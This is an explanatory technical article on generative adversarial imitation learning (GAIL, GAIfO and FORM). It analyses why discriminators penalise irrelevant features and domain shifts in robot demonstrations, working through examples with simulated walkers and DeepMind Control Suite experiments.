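# Sensitivity of generative adversarial imitation learning to irrelevant features and small domain shifts

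## How GAIL and GAIfO learn from demonstrations

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an artificial agent to copy behaviour from recorded demonstrations. A classifier learns to tell the recordings from the agent's attempts, and the agent earns reward for attempts that the classifier mistakes for recordings. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and showed that it can work from a handful of demonstrations. Its weakness is that the classifier can use any difference between the recordings and the attempts, including a background colour or noise pattern irrelevant to the task. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), a variant that needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, has the same weakness.

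GAIL and GAIfO are imitation learning methods. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as learning a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The expert is the agent that supplies the demonstrations, and the learner, or imitator, is the agent in training.

### A simulated walker

Walker, one of Ho and Ermon's test tasks, serves as the example throughout. It involves a two-legged figure in a physics simulator. At every time step the figure has a state, which consists of the positions and velocities of its body and joints. The observation is what the agent receives about that state, in this case 17 numbers. If the agent received a single camera image instead, the observation would leave out part of the state, because an image shows the figure's posture but not its speed.

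The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. For Walker, it is a small neural network that outputs the torques at six joints. The task's reward is a score for each time step, based here mainly on forward progress. An episode is one run, from a starting posture until the figure falls or time runs out. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over an episode. Ho and Ermon trained their expert this way, and it scored about 6,717 per episode, against 0.57 for random actions. An imitation learner never receives the task's reward, which experimenters use to grade the result.

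### Behavioural cloning and its errors

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the expert's action from each observation in the demonstrations. It has no discriminator, and the learner does not practise in the simulator.

Small mistakes grow when the cloned policy runs on its own. Suppose the walker leans slightly further forward than the expert did. The recordings contain few postures like this one, so the next prediction is worse and moves the walker into an even less familiar posture. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several causes of the first error, including too small a network, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and chance in the physics. The mismatch between the states in the recordings and the states the learner reaches is called covariate shift, and the growing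 mistakes are called compounding errors. An expert who stays available can correct them by labelling the states the learner visits. GAIL needs only the original recordings, but it requires a great deal of practice.

On Walker, cloning scored 32 with four demonstrations and GAIL scored 4,878, although GAIL's score varied widely between episodes. With eleven demonstrations, cloning reached 5,947 and GAIL 6,850. Cloning then dropped to 1,264 with 18 demonstrations and 1,599 with 25, while GAIL stayed above 6,800.

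These figures come from thinned-out demonstrations, each with only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), who used the same procedure in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that keeping only every twentieth time step is meant to make imitation harder, and that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete recordings. GAIL's advantage is therefore clearest when expert data are scarce, which is also when its classifier has the fewest expert examples to learn from.

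### The occupancy measure

Behavioural cloning compares single decisions. GAIL compares how often expert and learner end up in each situation, and the quantity that expresses this is the occupancy measure. For a policy π, a state s and an action a it is

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t, and π(a | s) is the probability that it then takes action a. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later visits count for less. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of a visit at the start. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the result a probability distribution over state-action pairs.

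The occupancy measure is a good target for imitation for two reasons. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's measure has the expert's policy. Also, a policy's expected total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all state-action pairs. The learner therefore has the same expected total reward as the expert under any reward that depends on states and actions, even if that reward is unknown. But the learner has to match every feature of the state, so if the state includes the colour of the floor, floor colour counts in the same way as the angle of a knee.

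Only a finite sample from the expert's true occupancy measure is available. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most state-action pairs never occur in the sample, so exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting them "simply due to lack of data". They replaced exact matching with a smoother penalty, which a classifier can estimate, on the difference between the learner's and expert's measures.

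### The training loop

The classifier, called the discriminator D, takes a pair (s, a) and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In the formulas that follow, an output near 1 means "expert". Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, with D near 1 for the learner, and trained the policy to make log D small. Santana notes that most modern code labels the expert 1. Swapping the labels replaces D with 1 − D and doesn't change the method.

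One round of GAIL goes as follows.

1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment and stores the pairs of state and action that result. For Walker, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs per round.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of expert pairs and learner pairs. Its loss is the cross-entropy: −log D for an expert pair and −log(1 − D) for a learner pair. A confident mistake costs a lot and a confident correct answer almost nothing.
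3. A fixed formula converts the discriminator's output on each learner pair into a reward, which is higher the more expert-like the pair appears.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of this reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Then the round starts again with the new policy. The demonstrations influence the policy only through the reward in step 3, so the learner is rewarded for matching the expert on whatever features the discriminator has picked up, relevant or not. The discriminator also has far less data from the expert than from the learner. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL needs as few as 200 expert transitions, but up to 25 million steps of practice by the learner.

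Written as one formula, with p_E and p_L for the normalised occupancy measures of expert and learner, the discriminator maximises and the policy minimises

E[log D(s, a)] over p_E + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over p_L − λH(π).

The last term rewards randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration. Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero on every task but one.

The best possible discriminator has a simple form. For any single pair, the part of the objective that depends on D is p_E log D + p_L log(1 − D). Its derivative, p_E/D − p_L/(1 − D), is zero when

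D = p_E / (p_E + p_L).

The optimal discriminator gives D = 0.9 to a pair that is nine times as common in expert data as in learner data, and 0.5 to a pair equally common in both. The logit, the discriminator's raw score before it is converted to a probability, equals log D − log(1 − D). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) shows that at the optimum this is log(p_E/p_L), the logarithm of the density ratio. Substituting the optimal D into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, in which case D is 0.5 everywhere.

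In practice, discriminators only approximate this optimum, because discriminator and policy updates alternate and neither network is fully trained before the other is updated. The discriminator is still trained toward this optimum, and the formula for it contains only two frequencies, with no term for the task.

### Three ways to turn the output into a reward

Step 3 leaves open which formula to use. Three are common. The original GAIL reward is −log(1 − D). The second is log D. The third is the logit itself, log D − log(1 − D), which comes from a related method named adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). All three rise as D rises, but their values differ a good deal:

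| D | Density ratio p_E/p_L | −log(1 − D) | log D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 1/99 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |

When D is near 0, meaning the discriminator assigns a high probability that the pair came from the learner, the reward −log(1 − D) is almost flat. Raising D from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only about 0.1 to this reward, but it adds about 2.3 to log D and 2.4 to the logit. When D is near 1, log D is almost flat. The logit changes at a constant rate with the logarithm of the density ratio over the whole range of D.

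The sign of the reward also matters when episodes can end early. Since −log(1 − D) is always positive, every further time step adds reward, and the walker gains by staying on its feet whether or not its gait resembles the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues call this a survival bonus. The reward log D is always negative, so the walker can avoid further penalties by falling. To correct both biases, they add an artificial absorbing state after the end of an episode and let the discriminator learn a reward for it as well.

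Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested this in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. On tasks with episodes of variable length, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed the advantage. They concluded that much of the learning in runs without the absorbing state came from the reward's bias rather than from imitation. Unless the experimenters have corrected for episode endings, a good score on a task like Walker is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about walking.

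### GAIfO: imitation without actions

GAIL's discriminator needs the expert's actions, which are often unavailable. Online videos of people performing tasks do not record their motor commands, and the torques in a human demonstrator's joints are very hard to measure. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) therefore gives the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, (s, s′), instead of state-action pairs. The training loop and the reward, −log(1 − D) with the expert labelled 1, stay the same. The learner now tries to match how often the expert makes each transition. Different policies can produce the same transitions, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they want the learner's actions to have the same effect as the expert's, even if the actions themselves differ.

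GAIfO's discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states because their order can carry information that single states lack. For example, a film of someone walking contains the same frames when played backwards, so only their order shows the direction of travel. For camera input, Torabi and colleagues gave the discriminator three consecutive greyscale images and the policy four.

Removing the actions hurts performance surprisingly little. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL in Torabi and colleagues' tests with low-dimensional states. When it learned from images, it did worse than the expert but matched an agent trained on the same kind of images with access to the true reward. Orsini and colleagues found discriminators without actions almost as good as discriminators with them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation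 Learning from Observation and Demonstration*. In a robot without randomness, the equations of motion allow only one set of torques for each feasible transition, so the action can be inferred from the transition. Their proof assumes that the expert and learner obey the same dynamics.

GAIfO only partly handles a learner whose body differs from the expert's. A heavier walker needs larger torques for the same stride, so copying the expert's actions would fail. GAIfO doesn't copy actions, but the heavier walker must still be able to get from s to s′ in one time step. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Learning from Observation* that a learner with different dynamics may be unable to follow the expert's sequence of states, and that methods for this case match the frequencies of single states instead. Video adds a further complication because the images show the body and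 the room as well as the movement.

### Three kinds of difference

Expert data and learner data can differ for reasons other than the learner's lack of skill, and the reasons call for different remedies.

A domain shift in an irrelevant feature is a systematic difference between the expert's and learner's settings that does not affect task performance. Suppose the expert walks on a grey floor and the learner on a blue one. The learner cannot change the floor's colour by walking differently, so the discriminator can separate the two sets of images perfectly even when the walking is identical. Floor colour is a spurious feature here, and hiding it from the discriminator would lose no useful information.

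A factor is undersampled when the expert and learner settings are alike but there are too few demonstrations to cover the factor's values. For example, the simulator might pick the floor colour for each episode at random from the same hundred colours for both expert and learner. Four demonstrations show at most four colours, so a discriminator that has memorised them can identify any image with another colour as the learner's. This could happen even if the true occupancy measures matched exactly, because the difference is in the sample, and more demonstrations would remove it. Hiding the factor is not always an option, though. If the slope of the ground varied instead, the learner would have to adapt its gait to slopes that no demonstration covers.

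Other differences make the expert's behaviour impossible for the learner to match. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low top speed that has to imitate a fast one. Two robots of the same make can also come to differ through a mechanical fault, a weakening battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor. A walker with weak motors cannot match a running expert however many demonstrations it has, and the discriminator can tell the two apart by speed. Speed is part of the task, so hiding it would discard some of what the expert was demonstrating. The sensible goal is the nearest behaviour the learner can manage, which requires someone to define "nearest".

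The density ratio does not distinguish an irrelevant difference, such as a blue floor, from a physical limitation, such as a weak motor. In both cases the expert's occupancy measure lies outside the set that the learner can produce, so identifying which mismatch matters requires knowledge of the task. Real demonstrations often combine several kinds of problem. For example, if a robot arm learns to stack blocks from a few videos of a person, the kitchen in the background is irrelevant, the starting position is undersampled because the videos show only a few, and some of the finger movements may be impossible for a two-pronged gripper.

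## Why the discriminator penalises irrelevant differences

The optimal discriminator depends only on the ratio p_E/p_L, so any feature that is more common in the expert's data than in the learner's, or the reverse, changes the reward. In an idealised case this is harmless, because an irrelevant feature adds the same amount to every policy's score and the best policy stays the best. The harm arises because actual training departs from this case in several ways.

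### An offset that should cancel

Split the observation into two parts. The task state s is what matters for the task, which for the walker is its posture and speed. The irrelevant feature b could be the colour of the floor. Assume that b is independent of s in both sets of data, that the environment draws b at the start of an episode and then keeps it fixed, and that nothing the learner does can change it. Independence means that p(s, b) = p(s) p(b), so the log of the density ratio splits into a sum:

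log [p_E(s, b) / p_L(s, b)] = log [p_E(s) / p_L(s)] + log [p_E(b) / p_L(b)].

The first part is the task term and the second is the offset. The argument is the same if s also includes the action or the next state.

Suppose the reward is the logit, which equals this sum when the discriminator is optimal, and every episode lasts T steps. Over an episode, the task terms add up to a total that depends on how the learner walks, and the offset adds T times a constant. Two policies that start on the same floor get the same amount from the offset, so their scores differ only because of the task terms. Discounting changes the size of that amount but not the conclusion.

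In an invented example, which the calculations below also use, the floor is grey (b = 1) in 95% of the expert's episodes and 5% of the learner's. The offset is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 on a grey floor and −2.94 on any other floor (b = 0). Over 1,000 steps, an episode on a grey floor gains about 5,900 more than one on another floor, and none of that difference is due to the walking.

The offset cancels only when episodes have a fixed length. If the walker can end an episode by falling, an offset of +2.94 per step acts as a large bonus for staying up, and an offset of −2.94 acts as a large penalty for it. Either could easily outweigh the task term. Chirra and colleagues estimated the log density ratios while agents learned a simplified arcade version of SpaceInvaders, and found most of them between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. They suspect that the logit reward did badly on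 their arcade games, where episodes could end early, because it was mostly negative.

It also helps if the reinforcement learning algorithm receives b as input. Many algorithms evaluate an action by comparing the reward that follows it with a predicted reward. A predictor that receives the floor colour as input can learn the offset and subtract it. Without that input, the difference of 5,900 appears as random variation, and the algorithm needs many more episodes to average it out.

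Independence can also fail, because a policy that observes b may learn to walk differently on different floors. The task term then has to compare the two gaits separately for each floor, but the offset does not change.

### Saturation

GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + e^ℓ), the softplus of the discriminator's logit ℓ. Its slope with respect to ℓ is D, so an improvement in behaviour that raises the logit by a small amount raises the reward by about D times that amount.

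If a walker's gait already matches the expert's, its task term is zero. The slopes below show how much a small change from zero would alter each of the three common rewards.

| Situation | Logit | D | Slope of −log(1 − D) | Slope of log D | Slope of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour hidden | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| b = 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
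| Extreme offset | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | almost 1 | 1 |

In the 95% of the learner's episodes where b = 0, an improvement in behaviour raises the reward a tenth as much as it would if the colour were hidden. At a logit of −10, it raises the reward only about 1/11,000 as much as it would with the colour hidden.

A small slope does not by itself prevent learning, since many algorithms rescale their rewards. But rescaling also enlarges the discriminator's errors, which can already be large. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tested this on Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a method similar to GAIfO that trains simulated humanoids to move like recorded people. They froze the humanoid's policy partway through training, kept training the discriminator, and found that the rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely.

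The curvature can also change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a steady gait has a task term that is always 0, and an erratic one has a task term that is +1 half the time and −3 the other half. With the floor colour hidden and the discriminator frozen, −log(1 − D) gives the steady gait 0.69 per step and the erratic one 0.68. On a floor with b = 0, the figures become 0.051 and 0.068, so the erratic gait scores higher. Under the logit reward, the steady gait would lead by 1 per step on every floor. So under the original GAIL reward, an irrelevant feature beyond the learner's control is not guaranteed to be harmless, even with a perfect discriminator and fixed episodes.

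The reward log D keeps its signal in the 95% of episodes where the original reward loses it. Such saturation results partly from the choice of reward formula, and it cannot explain a failure under the logit reward.

A near-perfect discriminator does not prove that saturation caused a failure. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-control model with seven billion parameters to copy a stronger teacher from a fixed set of recordings. In an early run, the discriminator saw states and actions, reached an accuracy of about 0.998 within a few steps and supplied the reward −log(1 − D). The model's success rate was 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before this training. Success stayed at about 26% when Zhu and Wang held the discriminator's accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8, and it was 26.2% in a later run that used joint positions and the logit reward. A run with the same discriminator recipe but a higher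 policy learning rate reached 68.8%. The runs differed in several settings at once, so they do not isolate a cause, but they make slow policy updates a serious alternative explanation.

### Values that the expert data never contain

In the 95-to-5 example, each floor colour occurs in both datasets. If b takes a value that never occurs in the expert data, p_E(b) is zero, so the optimal D is zero and the logit is minus infinity, however well the learner walks. A real network outputs a finite logit, but further training keeps lowering it.

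An undersampled factor has the same effect. If four demonstrations show four of a hundred equally likely floor colours, then 96% of the learner's episodes have a colour that appears only in the learner's data. In the other 4%, the colour is 25 times as common in the demonstrations as in the learner's data, which gives an offset of ln 25 ≈ 3.2.

A systematic domain shift, such as a grey floor for the expert and a blue one for the learner, leaves no overlap between the two sets of observations. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL in effect minimises, is then at its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every possible gait, so the learner cannot reduce it by walking more like the expert. Partial overlap helps only a little. In the 95-to-5 example, a perfect imitator still has a divergence of 0.49, so changes in gait can lower the divergence by at most 0.20.

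The general theory comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a discriminator compares them with real ones. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) considered two distributions that occupy bounded regions separated by a gap. They proved that a smooth discriminator can output exactly 1 on one region and 0 on the other, and be flat on both. Changing a generated image slightly then leaves the output unchanged, which gives the generator no direction in which to improve. They also showed that the generator's gradient under the original GAN objective is almost zero when the discriminator is almost perfect.

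Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the result also holds for regions that intersect, provided that the distributions lie on thin surfaces in a space of many dimensions and the surfaces do not happen to line up. Two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper may cross, but the crossing points make up a negligible part of either curve, so a classifier can ignore them. The divergence is still ln 2 however close together the surfaces are. In a test with a fixed, trained image generator, a new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even though the images were good.

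These results need some translation before they apply to imitation. An image generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator with respect to the image. A GAIL learner never uses that gradient, because the simulator sits between its policy and the observations, and it learns from the value of D as a reward. Diwan and colleagues supply the missing step. A policy-gradient update is an average of reward multiplied by ∇ log π(a | s). If the reward is a constant c, the average over actions is

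c × Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c × ∇ 1 = 0.

In episodes of fixed length, a discriminator that gives every learner observation the same low score therefore produces no update on average, only noise.

Diwan and colleagues also repeated the GAN test on AMP. They froze the policy at three points in training and retrained the discriminator on its data. Each time, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy within 75 updates. AMP still learns to walk, and they leave the reason open. One possibility they mention is that the learner's data keep changing, so the discriminator never settles into the perfect solution. In normal training it also gets only a limited number of updates between policy changes. Training may therefore never find a perfect discriminator even if one exists, but an irrelevant feature like floor colour makes one very easy to find.

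In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) simulated a discriminator that separates expert and learner images perfectly. They replaced the discriminator with an "oracle" that gave a reward of 1 to every expert image and 0 to every learner image. On a simulated block-lifting task, agents with this reward reached roughly half the score of the team's own method, TRAIL. When two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, they learned nothing useful. The agents probably reached half the score, despite a reward that ignored behaviour, because they also trained on the demonstrations. These were stored in their memory with a reward of 1, so the agents could learn that states resembling the expert's were valuable. Standard GAIL stores no demonstrations in the learner's memory and would not have this help.

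### Shortcut learning

The analysis so far assumes that the discriminator is optimal or close to it. An optimal discriminator includes the task term alongside the offset, and the learner could still use the task term under the logit reward. But a discriminator in training may never learn the task term, because it can reduce its loss using the irrelevant feature alone.

Under the cross-entropy loss, each example changes the network in proportion to its remaining error, which is 1 − D for an expert example and D for a learner example. Before training, D is about 0.5, so every example has an error of about 0.5. Once the discriminator has learned b in the 95-to-5 example, the error is 0.05 for 95% of the data and 0.95 for the exceptions, an average of 0.095. The network can still learn about walking from this remaining error, about half of which comes from the exceptions. If b separates the two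 sets perfectly, there are no exceptions, and once the logits reach ±10, every example has an error of about 0.00005. The network then hardly changes, even if it has learned nothing about gait.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Its example is a class in which every member has one distinguishing feature and only a fraction has a second, equally reliable one. A network trained on such data does not become confident about a case that shows only the second feature. This is a concern for imitation because a floor colour is visible in every frame of an episode, while a stumble is visible in only a few.

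A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), demonstrates the effect with only two input dimensions. A small network trained to separate two curved clusters of points uses both dimensions. When the points are shifted slightly, so that a straight line can just separate the clusters, a network trained on them uses the horizontal dimension almost exclusively. Longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser did not restore the use of the other dimension. The paper also proves a version of the effect for two features that the network learns jointly, in which strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other.

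The theorem covers two-class problems with cross-entropy loss, the kind a GAIL discriminator solves. It also assumes a fixed set of data and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly. Neither assumption holds in GAIL, so the theorem makes starvation in a discriminator plausible but does not prove it. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is the relevant one, because it keeps the network from learning weaker, accidental features. Which features dominate depends on how common they are and how easily the network can extract them. For example, a uniform change of colour is easier to extract from an image than the timing of a knee movement. A preference for easily extracted features is often called simplicity bias.

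In practice, it is hard to tell whether a discriminator relies on irrelevant differences. The benchmark *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), in which a peg plays a ball, varied only the distance between peg and ball in expert transitions. The discriminator's logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned something relevant to the task. But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to outputs between 0.50 and 0.52. *KlaskTron-IL* notes a possible shortcut. The expert's speeds lay within ±0.2 metres per second and the learner's within ±1.0, so the discriminator could have told them apart by speed alone. The outputs fit this explanation poorly, because a discriminator that relied on speed should have scored these transitions close to 1 if the test kept the expert's own actions.

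### What changes as the learner improves

Żołna and colleagues explain how the problem worsens during training. At first the learner performs poorly, and the discriminator can identify it from its behaviour or from irrelevant features. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes harder to tell apart from the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely more on the irrelevant features. The reward then becomes less informative, and performance gets worse.

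The split of the density ratio supports only part of this. As the learner approaches the expert, the task term shrinks towards zero while the offset stays at ±2.94, so the offset makes up a growing share of the logit. But an optimal discriminator includes the full offset from the first round, and the offset itself never grows, so something else must change for performance to rise and then fall. Gradient starvation is one possible explanation. Early on, the learner's falls and flailing are so obvious that the discriminator learns about behaviour, which may leave little gradient for learning the irrelevant feature. Once the behaviour is good, the irrelevant feature is the easiest thing left to learn.

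To test their account, Żołna and colleagues cut the learner's episodes short, so that its data rarely contained successful behaviour. Success then remained a reliable sign of the expert, so the discriminator could rely less on other features. This helped on three robot-arm tasks, most of all when the true task reward determined when to stop. Their account predicts this result, but stopping early also keeps the reward for reaching the goal high, which would help a learner even if there were no irrelevant features.

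In tests with frozen policies, Diwan and colleagues found that the rewards varied less the longer the humanoid had trained, and they expect training to become more stable as the learner nears the expert. This finding and the seemingly opposite one above can both be right. The AMP discriminator receives features of the humanoid's motion, and the learner can match nearly all of these to the recordings, so the two sets of data come to overlap more. A robot arm filmed by a camera cannot match the lighting or the starting layout of the table, so the overlap grows only as far as those features allow.

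### Features that the learner can control

The offset cancels only if the learner has no influence over b. A walker that can choose between grey and blue areas of the floor does influence it. If grey accounts for 95% of the expert's time steps and 5% of the learner's, the logit reward is 5.89 higher for each time step on grey than on blue. To gain as much by changing its gait, the walker would have to make its density ratio 361 times as large, so it will head for the grey area first.

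Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, make the same point with the well-known example of image classifiers that tell cows from camels by the background. They imagine a camera operator who controls the framing and is rewarded according to such a classifier. The operator may end up pointing the camera at a part of the scene with no animal in it. They argue that a learner may likewise settle into states that match the expert's data on irrelevant features but contain no meaningful behaviour. This is a thought experiment, and their tests on navigation and locomotion tasks do not look for this failure directly.

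This feature will probably do less damage than one the learner cannot control, because the offset shrinks as the walker spends more time on grey and grey becomes more common in its data. At 95% grey the offset is gone, and the discriminator must rely on another difference. The learner has wasted some practice, but any lasting harm depends on whether matching b interferes with the task, as it would if the grey area were too small to walk in.

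An image generator controls every pixel the discriminator receives, so it can change any irrelevant feature that distinguishes its images from real ones, such as the background. A robot can't change the room it acts in, and Żołna and colleagues suggest that spurious associations may be worse in motor control for this reason.

### Joint and conditional densities

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, attribute the sensitivity instead to occupancy matching itself, which both GAIL and GAIfO use. Occupancy is a global property, because how often an agent visits a situation depends on every route by which it could have arrived there, whereas a policy determines only what happens next, given the current situation.

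For GAIfO this difference is easy to write down. Let x_t be the observation at step t. A discriminator that sees pairs of consecutive observations estimates a ratio of joint densities, and this ratio splits as follows:

log [p_E(x_t, x_{t−1}) / p_L(x_t, x_{t−1})] = log [p_E(x_t | x_{t−1}) / p_L(x_t | x_{t−1})] + log [p_E(x_{t−1}) / p_L(x_{t−1})].

The conditional part compares what the expert and learner do from the same starting point, x_{t−1}, while the marginal part compares how often they are there. If x_{t−1} contains a feature that never occurs in the demonstrations, the marginal part goes to minus infinity and outweighs the conditional part, whatever the transition. Jaegle and colleagues therefore drop the marginal part in their method, FORM, which fits one predictive model to the expert's observations and another to the learner's. The learner's reward is the difference between the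 two models' log probabilities of x_t given x_{t−1}.

For a feature that stays fixed during an episode, the cancellation is exact in principle. If the floor was blue a moment ago, it is blue now with probability 1 in both settings, and the log of 1/1 is zero. Dropping the marginal part also loses no information about behaviour, because the probability of a sequence of observations is the probability of the first one times the conditional probabilities of the rest. A walker in an unusual posture has already been penalised for the transitions that led to it. The floor colour enters through the first observation, which the policy does not influence, so it would count at most once per episode, whereas the joint ratio counts it at every step.

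This holds only in principle. If no demonstration has a blue floor, the expert's conditional probability given a blue floor is zero divided by zero, so the data do not define it and FORM relies on a neural network's estimate. A network that has learned to carry the floor colour over from one observation to the next will estimate it well. One that has memorised the colours in the demonstrations may predict grey and assign the actual observation a tiny probability, which brings back the problem of missing overlap. Jaegle and colleagues found that the expert model needed moderate regularisation to guide imitation well, and they suspect that without it the log probability could go to minus infinity on transitions absent from the demonstrations. FORM has some protection because its reward is a difference of logs and does not saturate. An error that depends only on the floor colour would act as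 an offset and cancel in episodes of fixed length, but an error that varies with the walker's posture would not cancel.

The contribution of b does not cancel, even in principle, if b changes over time differently in the two settings. Suppose a lamp in the background switches on or off with probability 0.1 at each step in the expert's recordings and 0.5 in the learner's environment. Each switch then adds ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 to the conditional log ratio, and each step without a switch adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The learner cannot affect the lamp, so its best policy is unchanged, but at every step it receives a random reward or penalty unrelated to its behaviour. The lamp is on half the time in both settings, so a discriminator given single observations would find no difference in the lamp. Comparing occupancy is therefore more robust in this case.

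Some of Jaegle and colleagues' results with GAIfO fit their argument. Without regularisation, a discriminator given two consecutive observations scored 5.5 on a simulated cheetah running task, against 608 with single observations, although the single-observation scores varied enormously between runs. With a gradient penalty, both versions scored about 920. Their main comparison between GAIfO and FORM used single observations, so the discriminator did not estimate the joint density in the formula above. The discriminator's output also passed through a softplus transform, which flattens the reward when D is low, while FORM's reward has no such flat region. An advantage for FORM under irrelevant features could come from conditional densities, from the shape of the reward, or from replacing a classifier with two predictive models.

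## Random bits added to the observations: tests on the DeepMind Control Suite

Jaegle and colleagues measured the harm from irrelevant features by appending random bits to the observations of simulated robots and leaving everything else unchanged. GAIfO with a gradient penalty imitated the experts well without the bits, but did much worse when the demonstrations contained only a few of the possible bit patterns. FORM, the team's own method, held up on most tasks.

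### The tasks and the bits

The 13 tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a public collection of physics simulations, and involve six bodies: a jointed arm called Reacher, a cheetah, a quadruped, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Observations list measurements such as joint positions and velocities, with 6 numbers for Reacher, 67 for the humanoid and 78 for the quadruped. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most 1 point, so the highest possible score is 1,000. Because the length is fixed, a learner cannot collect extra reward by surviving longer.

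For each task, Jaegle and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 1,000 episodes of its behavior, or a million time steps. Ho and Ermon had trained their walker on 25 demonstrations or fewer. Jaegle and colleagues used more so that most methods would succeed without the random bits, and a failure with the bits would be hard to blame on too few examples of the movement itself.

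The experimenters then appended N bits to every observation. The bits stayed the same throughout an episode and had no effect on the body or the score. In the demonstrations, the bits came from a fixed pool of M patterns, but any pattern could occur during the learner's practice. N was 8 or 16, and M ranged from 1 to 1,000. A larger N makes more of the observation irrelevant, and a smaller M means the demonstrations show less of the variation the learner will meet.

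The bits are therefore an undersampled factor. Jaegle and colleagues compare them to the rooms in which people film a robot. The demonstrations show a few rooms, and the robot later works in others. M = 1 corresponds to filming all the demonstrations in one room.

The experimenters also rescaled the inputs so that each had a similar average and spread. After rescaling, a learner can no longer tell from a number's size whether it is a bit or a joint angle. Rescaling also matters in the cheetah's running task, where the largest number in the raw observation is forward speed, which almost equals the reward. Without rescaling, a learner that made all its inputs large would have scored well there without imitating anything.

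### How FORM learns

FORM, short for future observation reward model, has no discriminator. Its reward at step t compares the log probabilities that its expert model and its learner model give the next observation:

r_t = log p_E(x_t | x_{t−1}) − log p_L(x_t | x_{t−1}).

The reward is derived from the aim of matching the learner's distribution over whole sequences of observations to the expert's. Jaegle and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log p_L(X) − log p_E(X) over the learner's own sequences X. The first observation drops out because the policy cannot influence it, and minimising the rest is the same as maximising the sum of the rewards r_t.

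Training has two stages.

1. The expert model trains on the demonstrations alone for two million updates and then stays fixed. It outputs a mixture of four Gaussian distributions, which assigns a probability density to every possible next observation.
2. The learner practises and stores its transitions. Both models score samples from this store, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy with the resulting rewards, and the learner model takes a training step on the same data so that it keeps up with the changing policy. This stage repeats until the policy stops improving.

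Reinforcement learning algorithms normally assume that the reward formula does not depend on the policy, but p_L does. This is harmless because the gradient term that the algorithm leaves out is the average of ∇ log p_L(X) over the learner's sequences, which equals ∇ Σ p_L(X) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The learner model is meant to stop the policy from settling on the single most predictable behaviour. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, which practically never happens. A learner rewarded only for probable transitions would be pushed towards the equivalent of all heads. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, tested a reward that used only the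 expert model, in a method closely related to FORM. The learner scored much lower than with both models and reached the expert's level only when it had many demonstrations.

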